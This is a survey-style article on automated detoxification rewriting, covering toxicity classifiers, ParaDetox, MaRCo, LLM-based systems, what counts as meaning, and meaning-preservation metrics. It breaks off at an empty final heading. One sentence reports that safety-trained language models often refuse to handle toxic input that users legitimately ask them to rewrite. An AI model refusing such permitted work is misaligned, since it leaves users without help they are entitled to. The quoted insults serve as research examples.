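# Meaning Preservation and Collateral Erasure in Automated Detoxification Rewriting

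## What detoxification rewriting is and how it works

Detoxification rewriting is the automatic rewriting of abusive text to remove the abuse while keeping the message. Researchers in natural language processing treat it as a form of text style transfer, the task of changing one property of a text, such as its formality or politeness, without changing its content. TextDetox, a research initiative that runs competitions in the field, defines a good rewrite as one that is non-toxic, preserves the meaning and is fluent. "Toxic" is the field's umbrella term for rude, insulting or hateful language.

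In a mild example from *ParaDetox* (Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues, 2022), paid workers turned the internet comment "so why would anyone believe this moron?" into "so why would anyone believe this person?" and "so why would anyone believe somebody like him?" The original comment is the source, a system's output is the rewrite, and a human-written non-toxic version is a reference. Both references are polite and grammatical, but they may not mean the same as the source, because they drop its reason for disbelieving the man (he is stupid). Readers will disagree about whether that reason is part of the abuse or part of the message. Collateral erasure is a system's removal of anything that was plainly not abuse, such as a factual claim, a dialect form or the name of a social group.

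"Detoxification" also refers to two other processes. Filtering a corpus means removing whole texts that look toxic from a language model's training data, which would delete the comment above along with the disbelief it expresses. Steering a language model means adjusting the model, or how it chooses words as it writes, so that its own output is not toxic. Steering has no source text to be faithful to, and any non-toxic continuation of a prompt will do, as Hallinan, Liu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Detoxifying Text with MARCO*. Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen (2026), in *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models*, likewise list rewriting as a separate task with its own datasets.

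### Toxicity classifiers and sentence embeddings

A toxicity classifier is a model that scores how likely people are to judge a text abusive. Developers collect comments, ask people to label them, and fit a model that predicts the labels from the words. The best-known classifier is Perspective, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. According to *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023), three to ten crowd workers rated each of its training comments, and the label was the share of raters who found the comment toxic, so a comment that six out of ten found toxic was labeled 0.6. The model gives each new comment a score between 0 and 1, and whoever uses it chooses the cut-off. Logacheva and colleagues trained their own classifier on about a million sentences from Jigsaw's public data and counted a sentence as toxic if it scored above 0.8.

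Rewriting systems use such scores to pick the sentences that need rewriting, find the offending words, reward a model during training and grade the output, so the classifier's errors can affect every one of these steps. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study Perspective and identifies several weaknesses in its design. Perspective scores a text without considering the speaker, the target or the conversation, so the comment about the moron gets the same score whether it is a joke between friends or an attack on a stranger. Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity requires a comment to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to drive people out of a discussion, but the labelling instructions accepted either condition alone. Jigsaw also retrained the model without announcing every change. The service closes on December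 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, after which nobody can rerun the experiments that relied on it.

Researchers measure the second criterion, sameness of meaning, by comparing sentence embeddings. A sentence embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a sentence. Sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The score is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings u and v, treated as vectors, (u · v) / (|u| |v|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction. *Methods for Detoxification of Texts for the Russian Language* (Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2021) used an early and crude kind of embedding, the average of the vectors of the individual words. The model behind the *ParaDetox* scores was trained on pairs of paraphrases to place their embeddings closer together than those of unrelated sentences. An exact copy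 of the source scores 1. Changing "moron" to "person" lowers the score somewhat, but a single number for the whole sentence does not show which part of the meaning has changed.

### Deleting, masking and replacing words

The simplest method deletes every word on a list of offensive terms. Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues compiled such lists for a competition in 15 languages, ranging from 133 entries for Hindi to 141,000 for Russian (*Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025*, 2025). Deleting "moron" from the example leaves "so why would anyone believe this?" The result is polite and grammatical, but the question is now about a claim instead of a person. Word lists are still used. *Text Detoxification in isiXhosa and Yorùbá* (2026), which covers two languages with little training data, pairs a simple word-based classifier with replacements from a lexicon or from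 a stock of ready-made sentence pairs.

Mask-and-replace methods substitute other words for toxic ones. CondBERT, which Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues adapted to Russian, uses a simple classifier to assign each word a toxicity weight and blanks out the words above a threshold. BERT, a language model trained to guess missing words, then fills each blank, with a penalty on toxic candidates. However, the surrounding words often give little indication of what the original word was. For example, "man", "story" and "theory" fit equally well in "So why would anyone believe this ___?"

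MaRCo, the system of Hallinan and colleagues, replaces the word weights with a pair of language models. Both start from BART, a model trained to reconstruct damaged text. The "expert" then trains on a million non-toxic comments and the "anti-expert" on 100,000 overtly toxic ones. The system hides each word of the source in turn and computes, from each model, a probability for every word that could stand in that place. Call the two distributions P⁺ and P⁻. Their disagreement is

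d = ½ [KL(P⁺‖P⁻) + KL(P⁻‖P⁺)],

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution lies from another. After dividing by the average for the sentence, the system masks every position where d exceeds a threshold. At the end of "believe this ___" the anti-expert should favour insults far more than the expert does, so "moron" would go and "anyone" would probably stay.

MaRCo then writes the new sentence word by word. A third, unmodified BART reads the full source and tends to copy it, while the expert and anti-expert read the masked version and pull the copy away from toxic words. If z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the three models' raw scores for the next word, the system picks from

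softmax(z + α₁z⁺ − α₂z⁻),

where softmax turns scores into probabilities and the two α values set how hard each model pulls. A harmless word that the first step masked by mistake can come back here, since the pull at that position is weak.

This design can rewrite sentences that contain no swear words. In one of the paper's examples, the advice to "just talk like a white person" becomes advice to talk "like a good person". The rewrite removes the bias, but it also removes what the speaker was recommending. Human raters found MaRCo's output less toxic than CondBERT's 2.2 times as often as the reverse, but they judged only toxicity and grammar. Hallinan and colleagues measured meaning preservation with an automatic similarity score, which they acknowledge cannot distinguish the meaning a rewrite should keep from the meaning it should remove.

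### Learning from pairs

Deletion, CondBERT and MaRCo all work without examples of toxic sentences paired with good rewrites. With enough of these pairs, a model can learn rewriting much as it would learn translation. The pairs do not occur naturally, so Logacheva and colleagues had to commission them. They took 7,000 toxic sentences from each of three sources (Jigsaw's comment data, Reddit and Twitter) and put them through three crowdsourcing tasks.

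First, workers rewrote a sentence to remove the offensive tone while keeping its meaning, or skipped it with the answer "I can't rewrite the text". Skipping was meant for sentences that were senseless, already harmless, or abusive in their message itself. Next, workers compared the source with the rewrite and judged whether they meant the same. Finally, workers saw the rewrite alone and judged whether it contained offences or swear words. Three to five people checked each item, and the researchers kept only labels with an estimated confidence above 90 percent. They paid for a rewrite only if it passed both checks, and for a skip only if at least one other worker had also skipped the sentence.

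The procedure produced 20,437 rewrites of 12,610 sentences, at about seven cents each. The remaining 8,390 sentences ended up without a rewrite. Jigsaw's comments were the hardest, with 3,054 of 7,000 rewritten. A system trained on these pairs therefore learns from the sentences that people found easiest to detoxify.

The workers mostly edited lightly, making 1.36 changes per sentence on average. Some changes had nothing to do with abuse: they corrected typos and punctuation, put colloquial phrases into standard language, and in some cases replaced neutral words such as "dead" and "murder" with euphemisms. The pairs don't mark which edits were meant to remove abuse, so a model trained on them will learn the unrelated edits too.

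Even so, the pairs made a large difference. Logacheva and colleagues trained BART on them and asked six language-technology researchers to judge several systems' rewrites of 200 test sentences. One of these systems, ParaGeDi, uses a second model to shift a paraphrasing model's word choices towards a non-toxic style. The table shows the share of each system's rewrites that met each criterion, along with its rewrite of one sentence.

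| Method | Rewrite of "your types of examples are idiotic" | Non-toxic | Same meaning | Fluent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "your types of examples are" | 78.5% | 44.5% | 36.5% |
| CondBERT | "your types of examples are very interesting" | 93.5% | 25.0% | 61.5% |
| ParaGeDi | "Your types of examples are weird" | 93.0% | 41.5% | 87.0% |
| BART trained on ParaDetox | "Your types of examples are not good" | 83.0% | 92.5% | 96.0% |

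CondBERT removed the most toxicity but kept the meaning in only a quarter of cases. In this example, it turned a criticism into a compliment. BART kept the criticism but left more toxicity than CondBERT or ParaGeDi. The test somewhat favoured BART because the test sentences came from the same collection as BART's training pairs and because the researchers had removed sentences that could not be detoxified.

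### Large language models, and what leads now

The systems in the table are now outdated but still serve as points of comparison. Prompting a large language model requires no training for the task. The user supplies the source text with an instruction to remove the insult and keep the meaning, optionally after a few example pairs of toxic and detoxified text. *GPT-DETOX* (Pesaranghader, Verma and Bharadwaj, 2024) used this method with GPT-3.5 Turbo, and its best version with example pairs beat the earlier systems on ParaDetox. *Text Detoxification* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that models with safety training often refuse to handle toxic input, and that when they comply, they tend to recast the whole sentence, which puts at risk the parts that needed no change.

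The 2025 competition gives the broadest comparison. Its organisers ranked systems by a joint score from 0 to 1 that combines the three criteria. In the nine languages with training pairs, GPT-4 with a plain prompt scored 0.637, while mT0, an older multilingual model trained on such pairs, scored 0.675. In the six languages without pairs, GPT-4 scored 0.579 and mT0 0.572. Dementieva and colleagues concluded that prompting alone was not enough. However, the OpenAI models they tried date from June 2023 to January 2025, so the result is a poor guide to how well a model from late 2026 would do with a plain prompt.

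*GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (Dang and D'Elia, 2025) describes the system that ranked first in the automatic evaluation in both groups of languages. They fine-tuned Gemma 3, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters. For a comment like the one about the moron, the prompt would contain three similar toxic sentences from the collected data, a note of any listed insult, and instructions to identify the toxic element, work out the content, rewrite it in neutral words and check the result. The system scored 0.685 in the nine languages, against 0.854 for the human references. However, the paper describes choosing among three candidate rewrites by scoring each against the human reference, which weakens the comparison because a system in real use would not have that reference.

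A team called MetaDetox scored nearly the same without fine-tuning, at 0.6850 against 0.6852. It prompted DeepSeek with examples and step-by-step reasoning, generated several rewrites in different styles, and kept the one with the best similarity and toxicity scores. When the organisers used an LLM judge, a large language model that rates outputs in place of people, MetaDetox ranked first in those languages.

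Later work has refined both routes. Yu and colleagues fine-tune a model on a fifth of the ParaDetox pairs, after discarding pairs whose embeddings differ too much, and then train it further with reinforcement learning. The model produces several rewrites of each toxic sentence, and each rewrite receives a reward of λ · NonToxic + Sim. NonToxic is a classifier's probability that the rewrite is clean, Sim is the rewrite's embedding similarity to the source, and λ sets the balance between them. Training makes the model more likely to produce the rewrites with above-average rewards. The method needs far fewer human rewrites, but only the classifier and the embedding determine what counts as success during reinforcement learning.

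*AMEND* (Wang, 2026) prompts one small model to act as a minimal editor, a tone rewriter that turns hostility into firm but civil language, and a paraphraser. Separate prompts, which do not identify the role that wrote each candidate, then score the candidates for toxicity, meaning and fluency. The system rejects any candidate below 0.72 for meaning or 0.70 for fluency before it compares the rest, so that low toxicity cannot make up for lost meaning. It chose the minimal editor's version 57 percent of the time. The gains come from a narrow test of 100 ParaDetox sentences, which used a word list to detect toxicity and word overlap with the reference to measure meaning.

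On this evidence, the leading methods of 2025 and 2026 use large language models with either fine-tuning or elaborate prompting, and usually choose among several candidate rewrites. Language models have also begun to produce the training pairs. In *LLM in the Loop* (2025), GPT-4o-mini did all three ParaDetox tasks and produced 8,276 pairs from hate speech, so the same model wrote and approved the rewrites. For the French data in the 2025 competition, researchers tried model-written rewrites, found biases in them, and had a single annotator write all 600 by hand.

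### Where rewriting is used

The least intrusive proposal is to suggest a rewrite to the author. In 2021, Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues imagined a social network that detects toxicity while someone is typing and offers a non-offensive version, which the writer can ignore.

Writers have less control when rewriting is used for moderation. The gaming platform Roblox used to replace forbidden chat messages with a row of hash signs, which could hide a warning about a monster because it contained a swear word. Roblox's *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (2026) introduced live rephrasing instead, so that "Hurry tf up!" becomes "Hurry up!" The system tells everyone in the chat that it has changed the message, and the sender still faces the usual penalties for swearing. At launch, the feature covered only profanity, which is the easiest case because removing a swear word used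 for emphasis often leaves the message's claims intact.

Developers of language models also use rewriting. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) rewrites the toxic texts in a dataset instead of discarding them as a filter would, using a prompt and a small toxic model that steers the rewriter's choice of words. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) rewrites text that a language model has generated and uses the results to build a set of contrasting examples for detoxifying such models. No author reads these rewrites before they become training data, so a change of meaning that a forum user would notice at once can pass into the next model.

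## What counts as the meaning of an abusive sentence

People who disagree about whether a rewrite has changed the meaning often use "meaning" to refer to different things. A sentence has a claim, used here broadly for what it states, asks or urges. It has a target, the person or thing it is about. It shows the speaker's stance, such as approval or contempt, and how strongly the speaker feels. Its wording also reveals something about the speaker, such as their age, where they grew up or how well they know the listener. Detoxification aims to remove only the abuse, so a rewrite should keep all five except where one of them is itself the abuse.

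### Claim, target, stance, strength and voice

A lost claim is the most serious kind of damage, and it can be easy to miss. *Are Large Language Models Actually Good at Text Style Transfer?* (2024) gives language models a prompt with four sample rewrites to imitate. In one source sentence, the writer supposes that a man gave a woman "a couple of pats on the butt" and adds that she is "over dramatizing the whole thing". The sample rewrite changes "on the butt" to "on her person". This removes a fact that could decide whether the touch was harassment, even though the word "butt" insulted nobody. The rewrite keeps the dismissal of the woman's complaint, which is the part most likely to hurt her.

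Another sample cuts "fucking idiots" out of "except for those fucking idiots in the video". A reader can still tell which people the speaker means, but no longer that the speaker disagrees with them, because the sentence now reads as a neutral report of who holds a certain view. The rewrite must remove the contempt, which is abuse, but "except for the people in the video, who have it wrong" would have done so and kept the ordinary disagreement.

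Sometimes deleting a slur preserves the stance of a sentence without any added wording. An Arabic example that Dementieva and colleagues give from the 2025 competition accuses people of killing a man and then walking in his funeral procession, and it ends with a slur on them. The detoxified version drops the slur but keeps the accusation of hypocrisy, so it is still clearly critical.

Strength of feeling is harder to keep, because swearing is a common way to express it. The prompt's last sample turns "sue the shit out of the cops" into "sue the cops", which keeps roughly the same claim, target and stance but loses the speaker's hope for a crushing lawsuit. "Sue the cops for everything they have" would be closer. Swear words can convey the kind of feeling as well as its strength. In ParaDetox's three reference rewrites of "now i feel like an a*s", the writer feels "worthless", "very bad" and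 "bad". Someone who feels like an ass is embarrassed about having behaved foolishly, but "bad" loses the embarrassment and "worthless" replaces it with a graver feeling.

Rewriters seem to notice the last component, voice, the least. One ParaDetox worker rewrote "dude ham sandwich is the good sh*t" as "The ham sandwich, buddy, is the bomb", which keeps the enthusiasm but sounds like a different person. Another wrote "Dude ham sandwich is good", which keeps the voice but loses some of the enthusiasm. Few projects have a rule about voice, but the Tatar part of the 2025 competition required annotators to use only Russian letters if the original writer had done so. Losing the writer's voice is more serious when that voice is a dialect.

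### The argument from style

Researchers seldom defend the possibility of detoxification at length, but their descriptions of the task imply a short argument:

- Premise 1: Toxicity is a matter of style.
- Premise 2: Style can change while content stays the same.
- Conclusion: A system can remove abuse without loss.

Dementieva, Babakov and Panchenko nearly state Premise 1 in *MultiParaDetox* when they describe the task as paraphrasing a text from "a toxic surface form" into a neutral register. The premise fits the ham sandwich sentence well, since only one word in it is objectionable, but it does not fit everything that people call toxic. Logacheva and colleagues give two counterexamples: "Are you that dumb you can't figure it out?" and "I've finally understood that wiki is nothing but a bunch of American racists". They concede that the content of these messages is offensive as well as the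 form, and that any attempt to detoxify them would substantially change their meaning.

The premise also fails in the other direction, because a sentence can be hostile without being rude. Oh and Downey (2025), in *Does algorithmic content moderation promote democratic discourse?*, separate incivility from intolerance and argue that they have different implications for democracy. "People of that faith should not be allowed to vote" is intolerant but civil. A system that looks for toxicity in the style would find nothing to change. So Premise 1 holds for profanity and many insults but is false for messages whose point is to demean someone.

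Premise 2 comes from the wider field of style transfer. In *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text*, Troiano, Velutharambath and Klinger (2022) reason that if style and content are separate, a writer can change one without changing the other. A system learns p(t′ | s, t), the probability of a new text t′ given the original text t and a desired stylistic attribute s, such as "not toxic". They require the content of t′ to be similar to that of t, "for some definition of 'similar'".

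Their survey then asks whether every style can be transferred at all, a question they say the field rarely faces. They divide styles into those that people adopt at will, such as the register of a formal letter, and those that unintentionally reveal the author's personal characteristics. Swearing plausibly belongs to both groups. Most people can stop swearing in front of a judge, but the words they use among friends also reflect where they come from and whom they grew up with. The survey also reports that systems which preserve meaning usually change style only minimally, as one would expect if meaning and style were not fully separable.

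Another problem is that researchers can make Premise 2 true by definition. Logacheva and colleagues count sentiment as part of style, along with politeness and the author's gender and political preferences. By that definition, CondBERT changed only the style when it turned "your types of examples are idiotic" into "your types of examples are very interesting". Few readers would accept this, because defining sentiment as style excludes the writer's stance from the content before any rewriting begins.

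Swear words pose a special problem because using one is a kind of act. The philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out that speakers perform some acts by naming them, as when someone promises by saying "I promise". That act is easy to cancel, since a speaker who says "she promised" promises nothing. Fleming, in *Undecontextualizable*, argues that speakers can cancel the effect of curse words only with great effort. A broadcaster who merely quotes a curse word may still offend the audience. If the act is part of what the sentence conveys, no polite word can replace the curse without loss. But the same point can also support detoxification, since removing the word is an effective way to remove the offence that comes with it.

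Even if both premises were true, they would show only that a system can remove abuse without losing *content*. Concluding that it can do so without any loss requires the further assumption that content is all that is worth keeping.

### When "moron" becomes "person"

Annotators have to decide what counts as content. The ParaDetox workers who compared each rewrite with its source could answer only yes or no, and "this person" passed as a rewrite of "this moron". The working rule is that replacing an insulting noun with a neutral one for the same target preserves the meaning. In a Hindi example from the 2025 competition, "these people" likewise replaces an obscene name for a group.

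Under this rule, "moron" adds nothing to the content, although Logacheva and colleagues say that "Are you that dumb you can't figure it out?" cannot lose its insult without a change of sense. The difference seems to be grammatical. "This moron" refers to a man, and the question around it still makes sense without the insult. In the other sentence, the speaker is asking about the insult itself. Annotators therefore preserve what a sentence openly states or asks, but give up what it implies about the target.

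This convention is reasonable and settles many cases, but people often put their reasons into such phrases. "Why would anyone believe this liar?" contains an argument that is missing from "why would anyone believe this person?" If "liar" counted as an insult, the rule would treat the two questions as equivalent. Dementieva and colleagues acknowledged a similar limit in 2021, writing that deleting toxic words preserves content quite well except where those words carry meaning essential to the text. One way to avoid the problem is to restate the judgement plainly, as an Amharic rewrite in the 2025 competition does by turning "you filth" into "you are not a good person".

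The French data from that competition show roughly how much even careful rewriting changes. A computational linguist wrote the 600 rewrites by hand, and the organisers had an LLM judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compare each one with its source on a five-point scale.

| Judge's rating | Share of the 600 rewrites |
|---|---|
| Same content | 10.8% |
| Slight change in tone | 61.6% |
| Reduced emotional intensity | 24.3% |
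| Content not fully preserved | 3.0% |
| Content not preserved | 0.3% |

The organisers concluded that the rewrites largely preserve the content. This is right by their understanding of content, since 96.7 percent of the data received one of the top three ratings. But if tone and intensity are part of the meaning, only about one rewrite in nine kept all of it. The ratings come from a single model, and the scale is flawed because it combines tone, intensity and content, so a rewrite that changed the tone and also dropped a fact could receive only one grade. The same judge rated 96 percent of the rewrites as not offensive, so the annotator did the job the organisers had set, and a successful rewrite seems normally to have a softer tone.

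### The objection that content is not everything

In *NLP as language ideology*, Chronis (2026) objects to giving content this priority. A language ideology is a set of beliefs about what language is for and who uses it well. Chronis argues that the technology industry describes toxicity by contrasting civil, healthy, rational and referential language with toxic, unhealthy, emotional and indexical language. Referential language describes the world, while indexical language points to something about the speaker or the situation, as an accent can suggest where someone is from.

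Using examples from a detoxification dataset, Chronis argues that the focus on referential content neglects the poetic, expressive and social functions of language. "Dude ham sandwich is good", for instance, conveys an opinion about food but works poorly as banter between friends, which was presumably its purpose. She calls this outlook "referentialist" and says that it treats the participant in a rational public debate as the ideal speaker. She adds that the category of toxicity may reinforce exclusionary norms of white maleness, and that it encourages online behaviour that is profitable for platforms.

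The claim about platforms has some independent support. Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Use of the Words Health and Toxicity in Content Moderation* describes research which found that "toxic" and "healthy" are metaphors whose meaning depends on each moderator's background. According to that research, the metaphors let platforms present their interventions as care rather than policing. This evidence concerns the vocabulary of moderation, so it does not show that rewriting systems harm particular groups of speakers. Showing that would require comparing what the systems do to different people's sentences.

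The best reply to Chronis is that detoxification is meant to preserve only part of a sentence's meaning. Hallinan and colleagues define the task as removing toxicity while preserving "non-toxic meaning", which is a narrower goal than preserving all meaning. Contempt is expressive meaning, and a system that removes it by replacing "this moron" with "this person" is doing what its designers intended.

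This reply works for insults but not for the sentences about the sandwich, the lawsuit or the writer who felt like an ass, because the words removed from them did not express contempt for another person. ParaDetox's final check failed any rewrite that contained a swear word, even one aimed at nobody. Even under the narrower promise to preserve only non-toxic meaning, the rewrites should have kept the enthusiasm and the embarrassment, since neither was toxic. Chronis's criticism is therefore correct about much of the practice, even if it does not refute the stated aim.

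### Keeping the anger

*Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset built on the assumption that anger, sarcasm and dissatisfaction are part of a sentence's meaning. In its motivating example, a customer complains about a slow delivery and uses words like "trash" and "idiot". A filter blocks the message, while a typical language model makes it so polite that the service agent misjudges how upset the customer is. The goal is a version that is still angry but no longer abusive.

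The language model Qwen-Max drafted the rewrites, with instructions to replace only the toxic expressions and keep the emotional tone. Three native speakers then checked the drafts. They accepted 482 unchanged and corrected 1,085, about 70% of the usable drafts. After a second check, 1,556 examples remained. The most common toxic word in them is the Chinese for "disgusting", which people mostly use to express strong dissatisfaction.

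Wang and colleagues then had 17 language models rewrite the toxic sentences and trained a classifier to sort the results into toxic, neutral and polite. The desired result was neutral, meaning that the rewrite removed the abuse without making the tone courteous. GPT-4o did best, with 67 percent neutral rewrites, 15 percent polite and 18 percent still toxic. Models that produced fewer polite rewrites tended to leave more toxic ones. Only 5 percent of rewrites by OpenAI's o1 were polite, but the classifier judged 39 percent toxic. DeepSeek-R1 left 21 percent toxic and made another 21 percent polite. Scores on an automatic similarity measure differed much less, ranging from about 92 to 96 out of 100 across all the models. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact rates are weak evidence of how current models perform.

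Some of the apparent toxicity may be anger. Gemini 2.5 Pro removed 98 percent of the words that annotators had marked as toxic, yet the classifier put 31 percent of its rewrites in the toxic class. Wang and colleagues suggest that models which preserve strong emotion are more likely to trigger the classifier. If so, a developer who trains a system to satisfy such a classifier will push it towards politeness. The "neutral" label has a weakness too. The classifier is given only the rewrite, so it can identify a sentence as neither abusive nor courteous but cannot check whether the feeling matches the source.

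In a more direct test, the researchers showed annotators 100 pairs of rewrites, one neutral and one polite. The annotators chose the neutral one 79 times. The wording of the question probably favored the neutral version, because it asked which rewrite better preserved the user's original intent. It would be useful to know which version the people who wrote the messages would have chosen, and which the recipients would have preferred. Even so, the study shows that researchers can include the speaker's feelings in the specification and check for them. The neglect that Chronis describes results from how most projects have defined the task, and they could define it differently.

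### Sentences with no clean version

Wang and colleagues could ask for rewrites that were angry but not toxic because they had excluded hate speech and attacks on groups and kept only mildly toxic sentences. Even then, their annotators discarded more than half of what was left. Khondaker, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2024), in *A Framework for Detoxification with Explanations*, call a toxic text non-detoxifiable when nobody can detoxify it without altering its meaning.

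The more a rewrite has to preserve as part of a sentence's meaning, the more texts count as non-detoxifiable. "Are you that dumb you can't figure it out?" is non-detoxifiable if the rewrite has to keep the question about the listener's intelligence. If it only has to convey that the problem is easy, "This isn't hard to figure out" will do. If a rewrite has to keep the speaker's contempt, "so why would anyone believe this moron?" has no clean version either.

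Under the standards that annotators have used, a large share of toxic sentences is unsuitable for detoxification. The French team in the 2025 competition asked a language model, Llama 3.1, which toxic sentences were suitable. Among French Reddit sentences, the model rejected about half of those with a Perspective score of 75 or more out of 100, and 22 percent of those between 50 and 75. This filter was therefore most likely to remove the most toxic sentences from the test. The table shows what happened to the candidates in four datasets.

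| Dataset | Candidates | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| English (ParaDetox) | 21,000 toxic sentences | 8,390 ended up without a rewrite |
| French, Reddit portion | 12,601 toxic sentences | The model rejected 3,498 |
| Japanese | 3,488 possibly toxic sentences | The annotator rewrote 600; most of the others were toxic throughout |
| Chinese (Wang and colleagues) | 5,132 sentences that had passed earlier filters | Annotators discarded 2,856 as too toxic and 709 as not toxic |

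Other teams made similar choices without reporting a rate. The Italian team dropped tweets that were "excessively severe". For Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, a researcher sorted posts by hand into detoxifiable and non-detoxifiable and stopped after finding 600 detoxifiable ones. The Hebrew team kept only openly offensive comments and discarded borderline ones, which removed insults that depend on irony or insinuation, a different kind of hard case.

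There is a good reason to select. A test sentence with no acceptable answer cannot show which of two systems rewrites better, and Wang and colleagues argue that the hate speech in an earlier Chinese test set made its results misleading. But selection changes what a score means. Suppose that a share p of the abusive texts on a platform is non-detoxifiable, and that a system succeeds on a share s of the rest. Its success rate on all abusive texts is then

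s(1 − p),

while the benchmark reports only s. The Chinese annotators judged 4,423 of their candidates toxic and ended up with rewrites for 1,567 of them, or 35 percent. If the discarded sentences were all non-detoxifiable, a system with a benchmark success rate of 90 percent would succeed on about 32 percent of that pool.

The true value of p will vary widely between platforms, and none of these pools is a random sample of what people post. The competition's organisers attribute the high Japanese rejection rate to the source, a long-running and fully anonymous forum. In a game chat where most violations are stray swear words, p may be small.

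Selection also affects how systems behave. Because every sentence in such a benchmark has a good rewrite, declining to rewrite is never the right answer, and a system trained on the same kind of data has no examples of when to decline. Given the sentence about American racists, it will either leave the abuse in or change the speaker's meaning. However, Logacheva and her colleagues released the sentences that their workers could not rewrite, and the project's page, *Text Detoxification with Parallel Data*, suggests using them to train a classifier that predicts whether a text can be detoxified.

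Khondaker and colleagues instead kept non-detoxifiable texts in the training data for their system, DetoxLLM, and paired them with non-toxic outputs that do not preserve the meaning. The system therefore attempts a clean version of every text. A second model compares that version with the source and warns the user if their meanings differ. In a test that mixed ordinary ParaDetox pairs with rewrites of sentences that ParaDetox workers had found impossible to detoxify, this detector was right 83 percent of the time. The best general-purpose paraphrase detector was right 79 percent of the time, and several did no better than guessing.

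A warning that is wrong about one time in six is much better than none, at least when an author is there to read it. In the human evaluation of DetoxLLM, raters considered both toxicity and meaning for ordinary inputs, and gave 67.5 percent of the rewrites one of the top two grades. For non-detoxifiable inputs, they recorded only whether the output was non-toxic or was instead toxic or a generic statement, so the evaluation does not show how far the non-toxic outputs had moved from what the speakers wrote.

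## How meaning preservation is measured

To judge whether a rewrite has kept the message, researchers compare it with the source, with a human reference or with both, and usually express the result as a number between 0 and 1. An invented complaint shows how the common measures differ. The source is "The idiots at the clinic never warned her." A human reference reads "The people at the clinic never warned her." Four systems produce these rewrites:

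- Faithful: "She got no warning from the clinic staff."
- Negation flipped: "The people at the clinic warned her."
- Target changed: "The people at the school never warned her."
- Vague: "Things could have gone better."

Only the faithful version keeps the complaint. Flipping the negation clears the clinic of blame, changing the target shifts the blame to the wrong people, and the vague version contains no accusation.

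### Shared characters and words

The simplest measures count the text that two sentences share. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, counts shared words and short sequences of words. *Human Judgement as a Compass to Navigate Automatic Metrics for Formality Transfer* (Lai, Mao and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 45 style-transfer papers and found that BLEU was by far the most popular measure of content.

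chrF counts sequences of characters, usually of every length from one to six, so "warned" and "warning" earn partial credit. Let P be the share of the rewrite's sequences that also occur in the comparison text, and R the share of the comparison text's sequences that occur in the rewrite. Then

chrF = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R),

where β sets the weight of R relative to P. The 2024 TextDetox competition used β = 1. The table gives this score for the four rewrites, simplified to three-character sequences with the spaces left out.

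| Rewrite | Overlap with source | Overlap with reference |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Negation flipped | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| Target changed | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Vague | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The faithful rewrite scores about half as high as the two that get the facts wrong because it uses different words. Comparing the rewrites with the reference widens the gap, since the two wrong ones happen to share its wording. The reference would score 0.76 against the source, so two sentences that keep the same complaint can score 0.76 and 0.28. Only the vague rewrite gets an appropriate score.

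### Embeddings, entailment and translation metrics

The cosine between two sentence embeddings does not depend on shared wording, so the faithful rewrite should do better on it. The TextDetox competitions use LaBSE, an embedding model that works across many languages. In 2024 the organisers compared each rewrite with its source only. In 2025, Dementieva and colleagues added the reference:

SIM = w · cos(source, rewrite) + (1 − w) · cos(rewrite, reference).

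The vague rewrite should score low on either version. The flipped negation and the changed target are harder to catch because both sentences are still about a woman and a warning. The score may barely change when one word reverses the accusation.

Entailment measures ask a more precise question. Natural language inference models learn to predict whether one sentence follows from another. Babakov, Dale and colleagues (2023), in *Don't lose the message while paraphrasing*, used the Mutual Implication Score, which combines such predictions in both directions. Ideally, the complaint would give these results:

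| Rewrite | Does it follow from the source? | Does the source follow from it? |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Yes | Yes, apart from the insult |
| Negation flipped | No | No |
| Target changed | No | No |
| Vague | Yes | No |

The vague rewrite fails only in the second direction. Almost any complaint implies that things could have gone better, so a one-way test would pass it. The faithful rewrite also has a small problem in the second direction, because nothing in "the clinic staff" implies that they are idiots. A strict two-way test would therefore fail every rewrite that removes an insult with any descriptive content. Babakov and colleagues report rank correlations with human judgement of 0.62 to 0.77 for this score, depending on the dataset, but those figures are for changes of formality, where there is no insult to remove.

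Babakov and colleagues also checked whether rewrites kept specific details. Their 1,100 test sentences come from dialogues with booking assistants and similar services, and each has a list of details, called "slots", that the rewrite must keep, such as a film title or a time. "Red Joan sounds great" may become "red joan is cool" because the rewrite keeps the title. A program converts numbers, times and place names to a standard form, so that "fourteen" matches "14", and then calculates the share of slots kept. If "clinic" were a slot in the complaint, this check would catch both the version that says "school" and the vague version. It would miss the lost "never", because slots are for names and similar details.

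Another group of measures comes from machine translation. Developers train models such as COMET and its successor XCOMET to predict how human raters would score a translation, given the original, the translation and a reference. For detoxification, the toxic sentence replaces the foreign original. Missing negations and wrong nouns are typical translation errors, so the models' training data probably included them. However, omitting "idiots" would also be a translation error, so the models may penalize a rewrite for removing the insult unless the reference, which also omits it, offsets the penalty.

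XCOMET is also hard to classify as a measure of either fluency or content. Protasov, Babakov and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Text Style Transfer*, recommend it for both, while the 2025 competition used a compressed version, XCOMET-lite, as its fluency score. A low score therefore does not show whether a rewrite reads badly or changes the meaning of the original.

### Human raters and LLM judges

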